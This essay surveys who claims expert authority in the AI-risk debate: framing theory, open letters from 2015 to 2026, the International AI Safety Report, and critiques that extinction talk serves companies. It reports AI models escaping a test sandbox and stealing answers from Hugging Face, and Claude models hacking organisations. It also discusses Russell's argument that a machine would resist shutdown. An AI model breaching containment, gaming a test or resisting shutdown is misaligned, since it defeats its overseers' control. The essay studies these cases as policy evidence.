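# Who speaks for expert knowledge in the public debate on AI risk: scientists, companies and campaigns

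## Frames, experts and interests: the background

The debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is partly about who may speak for expert knowledge. Academic researchers, companies that build AI and organisations that campaign over AI policy all tell the public what experts know and what governments should or should not do about it. Each group also makes claims about who is really behind the others' message. Much of the debate concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Another part concerns immediate harms, the damage AI does now, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost jobs or harm to children.

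### One sentence and three accounts of it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first two signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The next three are Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

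The organisers presented the statement as a scientific warning. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) begins "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the text below it lists authors of the standard textbooks, three Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists among the signatories. This is the expert-led account, in which independent scientists drive the debate.

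The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle covered the same event on the same day, but its headline used a different noun, "executives": *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A warning from executives may make readers wonder what the executives gain from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) recalled an argument the paper's columnist Brian Merchant had made two months earlier, that for someone in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk about AI "serves your marketing strategy". In this industry-led account, companies are the driving force.

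The same article also contains an early version of a campaign-led account, in which organised and funded advocates drive the debate. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz observed that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated, without offering evidence, that the media campaign might have some link to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funders. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then helped to write them. The danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. The Center is open about campaigning. Its press release gives its mission as "research, field-building, and advocacy", and its announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving extinction risk "further into the overton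 window", the range of ideas that count as respectable in politics.

All three accounts have some basis in fact, and the list of signatories shows why they are hard to separate. The Center labelled each person either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Altman is in the second group, but Hassabis and Amodei, who also run AI companies, are in the first. Hassabis could therefore be one of the "scientists" in one headline and one of the "executives" in another.

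### What a frame does

Communication scholars call this kind of choice framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the definition that most later work builds on. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable in a text, so as to promote a particular view. A frame can define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' actions as atheistic aggression and presented US support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence may perform several of these functions, and a frame need not include all four.

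The 2023 statement performs some of them much more fully than others.

- Problem: human extinction. The sentence is explicit about this, and it contains no mention of immediate harms.
- Cause: "AI", and nothing more specific. The sentence does not mention the companies that build the systems, the competition between them or the people who might misuse the results.
- Judgement: the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveys how grave the danger is. Nobody receives any blame.
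- Remedy: "mitigating" the risk as "a global priority". This ranks the problem without choosing a measure, so a supporter of a treaty, a licensing scheme or more laboratory research could sign with equal comfort.

Entman argued that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes, and the omissions here probably help to explain why the coalition is so broad. The heads of three leading companies would have found it harder to sign if the sentence had named competition between companies as the cause, or a halt as the remedy. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is more specific in the press release, where he calls for guardrails, new institutions and an international effort equal to the one against nuclear war.

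Sceptical readers of the statement also use a frame. They see the problem in the people talking about AI rather than in the machines, attribute the warning to commercial or organisational interests, judge it self-serving, and suggest discounting it. Someone who accepts that frame may never ask how dangerous AI is.

### How framing contests work

In a framing contest, rival groups try to get their own frame accepted and to discredit the others. The idea comes from research on social movements, which Benford and Snow (2000) reviewed in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*. A movement's opponents try to rebut, undermine or neutralise its version of reality, a practice called "counterframing". The movement then adjusts its frame to limit the damage.

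Benford and Snow's analysis of credibility helps explain why so many of these attacks target the speaker. They argue that credibility depends on whether a group's claims are consistent with each other and with its conduct, whether events appear to support the claims, and whether the audience respects the speaker. American peace groups in the 1980s therefore recruited former members of the defence establishment, including an admiral, to speak at rallies. The list of textbook authors and prizewinners in the Center's press release serves a similar purpose. But when a message's credibility comes from the speaker, an opponent can weaken the message by discrediting the speaker, without addressing its content. Opponents can also attack inconsistency between claims and conduct, for example when a chief executive signs a warning about extinction and then goes back to building the systems in question.

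Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, applied this theory to AI. They analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million social media posts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they found was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Interviewees who engaged with the moral side of this debate tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. The researchers also describe "marketing ploy" as a ready-made frame for dismissing talk of powerful AI, and say that scandals over exaggerated technology, such as that of the blood-testing company Theranos, have made this frame more persuasive.

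People who issue warnings have learned to expect attacks on their motives. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next sentence was "This is not a marketing stunt", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Benford and Snow describe the same tactic among the Chinese students of 1989, who expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries and chose reformist language to weaken the charge.

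A warning can also lose part of its message as it spreads. Anthis and colleagues suggest that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. As an example, they cite Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The mechanism is plausible, but this evidence is anecdotal, and the study did not measure the effects of frames. The wider literature has a similar gap. Benford and Snow complained that studies of framing contests explain little about who wins, beyond the circular observation that the winners had the more resonant frame.

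### Belief, policy and interest

These debates tend to mix three questions that call for different evidence: what experts believe about AI, what policy should follow, and who benefits from making these claims. Surveys and published arguments help show what experts believe. Judging a policy requires considering its likely effects and what people value. Working out who benefits largely means looking at money, careers and influence.

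The letters of 2023 show that people can agree on the danger of AI without agreeing on policy. In March an open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. The Los Angeles Times noted that it did not have the support of executives from the major AI companies. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the sentence about extinction. These positions need not contradict each other. Two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at five per cent, but one expects a pause to give safety research time to catch up, while the other expects it to hand the lead to less careful developers. A survey of expert opinion on extinction would not detect their disagreement about what a pause would do.

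Movements against nuclear weapons met the same difficulty. Benford and Snow report that peace groups of the 1980s agreed that nuclear war was the threat but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame the arms industry, runaway technology, capitalism, moral decline or one of the superpowers. Even full agreement on the facts may not determine what people choose. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When people read that the safer programme would save 200, 72 per cent chose it. Only 22 per cent chose it in another group, who read that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome.

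Whether AI could cause extinction depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them, and Altman's commercial position changes neither. But a speaker's interest does affect how much a listener should learn from hearing the claim. Suppose the listener initially thinks the claim has a one in ten chance of being true. If the speaker would be just as likely to make it were it false, hearing it should leave that estimate unchanged. If the speaker is three times as likely to make it when it is true, the estimate should rise to one in four. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning worthless as testimony, but it does not turn the warning into evidence that AI is safe.

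This is why it mattered that Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely. Leaving removes one motive but perhaps not others, since people also have a stake in their reputations and convictions. The same discount applies to an investor who calls the danger imaginary. It also applies to news reports. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools.

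### Four positions

Prominent experts range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such differences of interpretation start to matter politically when they produce coalitions and demands. Four positions recur.

- People who hold the warning position believe that leading scientists see grave danger in advanced AI and that governments should act on it. They regard waiting for certainty as a mistake, much as it was with pandemics before COVID-19.
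- On the company-interest position, talk of extinction mainly serves AI companies, by making their products look powerful and their executives indispensable to regulators. Some who hold it add the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms.
- Defenders of the innovation-freedom position want development to be free until someone shows harm, and they see the alarm as a funded campaign. Many also argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China, two beliefs that Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, attributes to the "Tech Right".
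- Supporters of the public-control position want citizens, rather than experts or companies, to decide how society builds and uses AI. For the group Gage calls "AI Populists", the problem is who controls the technology and not the technology itself.

These positions overlap. Someone may fear extinction and also want citizens to decide, and groups from both camps have signed the same declarations. People who hold the company-interest and innovation-freedom positions both distrust the alarm, but they suspect different people and disagree about whether the industry needs more rules or fewer.

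### An outline of dates

- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial.
- March 2023: Elon Musk and many people in the field called for a six-month pause in AI development.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety released its sentence on extinction.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.
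- August 2025: Technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.
- March 2026: Unions, faith groups, parents' groups and AI safety organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.
- Early September 2026: Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and other leading researchers backed the warning, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported.
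- Late September 2026: Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI by AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.
- October 2026: Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported.
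- November 2026: Democrats won control of Congress in midterm elections that, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, described, voters' opposition to AI data centres helped to shape.

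## The view that scientists are warning and governments should act

People who hold this view argue that companies are building AI systems nobody can reliably control, and that governments should step in before these systems become much more capable. Its best-known scientific defenders are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook of the field. Russell's core argument, which predates ChatGPT, is that a machine can be dangerous without malice if it competently pursues a badly specified goal. It would even have a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot reach its goal once switched off. Hinton adds that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and in late 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio often stresses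 the speed of development, as in the CBS News headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Until recently, much of this was theory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*, OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails and was testing their hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Instead of solving one of the tests, the models got out of the sandbox and stole the answers from Hugging Face without being told to. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations.

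Those who warn about AI risk see these incidents as small cases of Russell's problem, because the models pursued the goal in a way nobody wanted. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). These readings could both be right, since a stronger sandbox would have contained the models, and models that better understood the test's purpose would not have tried to get out.

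The case for government action then runs in steps.

1. Qualified people think there is a real probability of catastrophe. The most cited figure is a median of 5 per cent in a survey of machine learning researchers.
2. The loss would be vast, and nobody could undo it.
3. Safety standards, inspectors and treaties take years to set up, so governments that wait for proof may act too late.

The conclusion that governments should act now also depends on the premise that some measure available to them would lower the risk enough to justify its drawbacks. Hinton, Bengio and Russell argued for such measures in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*. In the press release from the University of Oxford (2024), Russell called it "utterly reckless" to make AI more capable before anyone understands how to make it safe, and complained that sandwich shops face more regulation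 than AI companies.

### How small a probability is enough

The philosopher Huw Price gives the clearest defence of moving from the first two steps to taking the risk seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) states the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers' warnings about the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers thought the true figure was about one in 100.

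Because eight billion lives are at stake, Price borrows a stricter standard from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. Multiplying each probability by eight billion gives the expected number of deaths.

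| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (aviation) | 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 (NASA managers' target) | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100 (NASA engineers' estimate) | 80 million |
| 1 in 20 (the survey median) | 400 million |

The comparison with flying is loose, since airlines repeat flights millions of times and humanity can go extinct only once. But the gap between the first row and the last is so wide that the exact standard hardly matters. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a one in 100 chance that the people who say 5 per cent are right, and otherwise sees no risk. The sceptic's estimate is then one in 2,000, or 5,000 times the aviation standard. To get below that standard, the sceptic would have to put the chance that they are right below one in 500,000.

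Price wrote the paper in reply to a *Nature* editorial of June 2023, which urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". The editorial also suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies. Price replies that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price argues that with extinction the worse mistake is to dismiss a real danger, so those who want to dismiss it carry the heavier burden, even if they are experts, and that *Nature* had not assembled the expertise to meet it. Price also rejects the idea that people must choose between present and future risks. In survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about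 AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found no consistent sign that headlines about one kind of risk reduced concern about the other.

Critics can object that if tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem known in philosophy as Pascal's mugging. NASA's target of one in 100,000, with seven lives at stake, allows 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. Matching that with eight billion lives at stake would require a probability below one in 114 trillion, which nobody can establish for any new technology. Price replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair reply, but it depends entirely on the experts' numbers, and the survey Price cites for them polled people who already worked on long-term AI risk.

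The principle also does not determine which policy to choose. About 30 million people die worldwide in six months. If a six-month pause delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, 300,000 more people would die. The pause would then have to cut the probability of extinction by about one in 27,000 for the expected number of lives saved to match the number lost. (This counts only people now alive; including future generations would favour the pause.) That is a small reduction for someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent. Someone who puts it at one in 10 million could not support the pause on these figures, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. That person should still want research and monitoring, which cost little. Price's rule sets the same low bar for the risks of remedies, so governments would also have to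 take seriously any small chance that enforcing a worldwide halt would lead to war between nuclear powers.

### The public statements, 2015 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's first letter, in January 2015, asked for research but not for restrictions. The signatories wanted AI systems to "do what we want them to do". They included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Russell, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Much of the press coverage led with Hawking and Musk, and within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The field has not been as united behind a public statement since, probably because every later one has asked for more.

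The Future of Life Institute's next letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), demanded far more. Published that March, it called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Its stated worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. The letter drew a great deal of attention, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Within days, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a reply in which they called the letter misleading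 and said it ignored the real risks.

The Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction followed in May. It called for no restrictions, and the heads of the leading companies signed it. The Center wrote that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. One stated aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Researchers who worry privately may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of signatories removes some of that fear. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament.

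In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further still, calling for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would let the public block development even if scientists judged it safe, which brings the statement closer to the public-control position than the earlier texts were. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the businessman Richard Branson and, as The Decoder reported, Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. According to the explainer *What open letters have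 been written about AI safety?*, no leader of an AI company had signed that month.

Statements became much more frequent in 2026. In July an assembly of Nobel laureates met in Italy, which Dumont (2026) described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* as a call for global safeguards. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 200 participants adopted a declaration calling for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions and for work towards a coordinated slowdown.

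Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems could build their successors faster than people can supervise. They argued that no company or country can safely slow down alone, because competitors would overtake it. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years.

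Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape that letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes it weaker as independent testimony than a letter from academics, although the signatories were asking for tools that would constrain their own employers. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, also overstated the request when it reported that researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". The letter said that society may need "the option to buy time", which is a request for the means to slow development and leaves open when to use them.

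Academic scientists were more prominent in the autumn. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* that more than 100 experts, including Hinton, asked in September for independent evaluators inside every leading AI company. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, a signatory who formerly led a team at Anthropic, said that companies should not be "grading their own homework". The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that do this kind of evaluation, organised the appeal, so its members might gain work from the proposal. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised to admit outside evaluators.

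In October, Hinton and Bengio joined the signatories of *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which lists 420 names. Its demands are the most technical of the series:

- Developers should at first disconnect AI systems capable of cyberattacks from the internet.
- An international body should set standards for containing such systems and keep a record of failures.
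- Developers should have to report security incidents to that body, which would eventually publish them.

David Lie, a signatory at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that the drafters had first consulted both AI and security specialists. The text reflects this, describing the summer's break-ins both as evidence for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended, and as an "irresponsible lapse" in ordinary security. LeCun's view is close to the second description, but he did not sign. Governments had taken different positions. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient for the risk of rogue AI systems, while Canada's AI minister had already suggested an international "technology stability board" with similar duties.

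### What a signature shows

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They report that they emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

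The signatories wanted to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted the public to notice. Their fears varied just as much. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems, while Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". But they all thought that development was moving too fast and that AI should not be left entirely to the free market.

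The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, which would exaggerate the disagreement. Still, the interviews show that not everyone who signed the letter agreed with all of it. The organisers knew this, since the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) begins with a notice that its explanations do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

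Signing the pause letter was good evidence that someone thought AI was moving too fast, but poor evidence that they feared extinction, since people signed with and without that fear. Signing the one-sentence statement of May 2023 is better evidence of that fear because the statement covers little besides the risk of extinction.

Even a short statement can be interpreted in different ways. The superintelligence statement uses the word "prohibition", but Russell, who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, The Decoder reported. A ban that ends once developers can show their systems are safe resembles the licensing of medicines. But a legislator would be wrong to count Russell's signature as support for halting research.

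Missing names are just as ambiguous. LeCun's absence reflects a disagreement he has explained in public. Hinton did not sign the pause letter either, and later said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies before he left his job at Google. Lists of signatories do not record how many people declined or why, so measuring what share of a field agrees requires a survey.

The total signature counts are also of little help in measuring expert opinion. The institute's page for the pause letter shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec counted over 50,000 within two months. The superintelligence statement has 71,390 signatures on its own site and 134,015 on the institute's list of letters. The institute checks email addresses and removes duplicates, but anyone may sign, so both are public petitions with some experts listed at the top.

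### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists can also put their authority behind a warning by assessing the evidence jointly and leaving the demands to others. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after their summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

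About 100 experts contribute to each full edition. Specialists draft the chapters from published research. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts, as does a panel of representatives nominated by some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The chair and the writers decide the final content. At the UN's climate panel, the best-known model for such work, governments approve the summaries line by line. The AI report's writers have more freedom, but no government has committed itself to their wording.

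The report makes no policy recommendations, partly because its mandate is to summarize the evidence, and governments that disagree about regulation can still share such a summary. China and the United States both nominated members to the panel for the first full edition. The other reason is that evidence alone does not settle how much risk to accept in return for which benefits. The first edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which measures taken early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

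A report can also record disagreement more easily than an open letter, whose signatories all endorse the same text. On loss of control, the 2025 edition divides expert opinion into people who find it implausible, people who think it likely, and people who think it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The last group makes Price's argument. In an open letter, the second and third groups would sign the same sentence, and a reader could not tell how many signatories expect the disaster.

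The report makes no recommendations, but the choice of which risks get a chapter still frames the subject. The first edition covered biased outputs, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control, a wider range than the extinction statement. Bengio is responsible for a neutral summary of the evidence and also signs letters demanding a prohibition, which gives readers who distrust the letters a reason to look closely at the report. They can check each claim against the research cited for it.

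## The view that talk of extinction serves AI companies

Some people think that the firms building AI profit from the public's fear of it. One of them is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for investigating the industry's harms and hype. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complained that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei avoid discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" and market them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Gebru said the three men also lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

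The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They call people who promise an AI paradise "boosters" and people who foresee extinction "doomers". They argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and will produce something autonomous and powerful. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats the book's verdict that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent. Many critics on the left use "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

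A fear that is profitable can also be well founded, so critics who hold this view also need an argument about the machines. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers talk about a model's goals because this helps them predict what it will do. Seymour accepts that as shorthand but objects when they treat the supposed goals as real causes, which could then produce further goals such as avoiding shutdown. But a system can do damage without any inner life. OpenAI's models stole the test answers from Hugging Face, whether or not "goal" is the right word for what led them to do it.

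Seymour does not doubt that the researchers who warn of extinction mean it. Proof of sincerity would answer the claim that people in the industry warn in order to make money, but not the claim that their companies make money from the warnings whatever the motive. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, sets aside even the accuracy of the industry's claims, arguing that hype matters because it concentrates power and resources in the industry and leaves the public with no say over AI's direction.

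### Fear as advertising

An investor who believes a warning that AI could destroy civilisation must also believe that AI is extremely capable, which makes the company's product look impressive. The warning also brings the company free news coverage. Jones (2026) remarks in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of that coverage.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) compare the alarm about AI with what sociologists call a moral panic, in which the press, politicians and experts typically inflate a minor incident into a threat to society and blame a marginal group. With AI, they argue, much of the alarm comes from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading laboratories, who are warning about their own product. The same people ask for vast amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental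 rules so that they can build faster than China.

If fear works as advertising, company leaders should talk more about AI's future powers than its present faults, and be especially vocal when they need money. Some events fit this prediction. For example, Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but describes him as "not worried enough to delay going public".

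However, a sincerely worried person might have written at the same moment. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he spoke then because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Other evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the alarming headlines that Luccioni and LaCroix collect reports that Anthropic warned of existential risks in a filing. US law requires companies that sell shares to disclose material risks, so lawyers may have had more to do with such a warning than marketers. Luccioni and LaCroix's paper is theoretical and does not measure whether warnings bring in customers or investors.

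The history also makes it hard to treat the fear as the industry's invention, although Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story that the industry imposed. Seymour traces the fear to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and notes that it was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, years before the company had much to sell. But Seymour concludes from this history that once people believe somebody will build a dangerous machine, they can justify building it themselves on the ground that less scrupulous people would otherwise build it first. Fear then helps to attract money and staff, even if it scares some customers.

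Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once they lost candidates over it. He presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, but it is also an admission that a reputation for caution is commercially useful. That is easier to establish than the claim that talk of extinction helps sell AI products.

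### Fear as distraction

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction takes up legislators' and journalists' limited time and pushes aside demands to regulate AI already in use, so companies avoid costs they would otherwise face now. Someone worried about biased hiring software wants regulators to act against the companies using it, while someone worried about superintelligence may settle for research on systems that do not yet exist.

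The idea predates the companies' warnings of 2023. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars came from fields ranging from computing to literature, and most did not identify as male. They thought that stories of threat and of miraculous solutions both distracted the public from what AI could do, and they blamed the media and science fiction as well as big technology companies. The researchers recorded the scholars' opinions and did not set out to measure the stories' effects.

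Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, tries to show how talk of extinction affected politics. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. In early 2023, before the open letters, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 had listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction sentence and within seconds praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

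Some of this is suggestive, but the dates weaken the argument. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Commission's main proposal to loosen it came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. ChatGPT's release between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speech also gave officials a reason to revise their list of risks, even without pressure from companies. Kayser-Bril makes the episode look more like a company campaign than it was by attributing the extinction sentence to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organised it, and two academic scientists headed the list of signatories.

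A stronger example concerns responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology, and drew attention away from ordinary questions of negligence and product safety. Managers are less accountable if their company can blame the machine. Yet the scientists who signed October's open letter blamed poor security as well as misaligned AI. People can keep both concerns in mind, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines suggest that most readers do, though the experiments cannot show whether parliaments give time to both.

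Bender and Hanna also object to the priorities of people who say they fear for humanity. In a passage quoted in Eye magazine, they write that such people ought to be working as hard as possible to cut carbon emissions, but that instead there is "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that need more and more energy. This charge of inconsistency applies to executives who warn of catastrophe while building data centres, but not to people such as Hinton and Bengio, who have asked the companies to stop.

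### Fear as a route to favourable rules

Fear can also help established companies by producing rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. If complying with a safety law cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.14 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $7 billion in October 2025, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Luccioni and LaCroix think licences and costly compliance procedures could protect the leading laboratories in this way, depending on how governments design them. They add that if the public comes to see AI as an unprecedented threat, it will defer to the few people who understand the technology from the inside, most of whom work for the companies.

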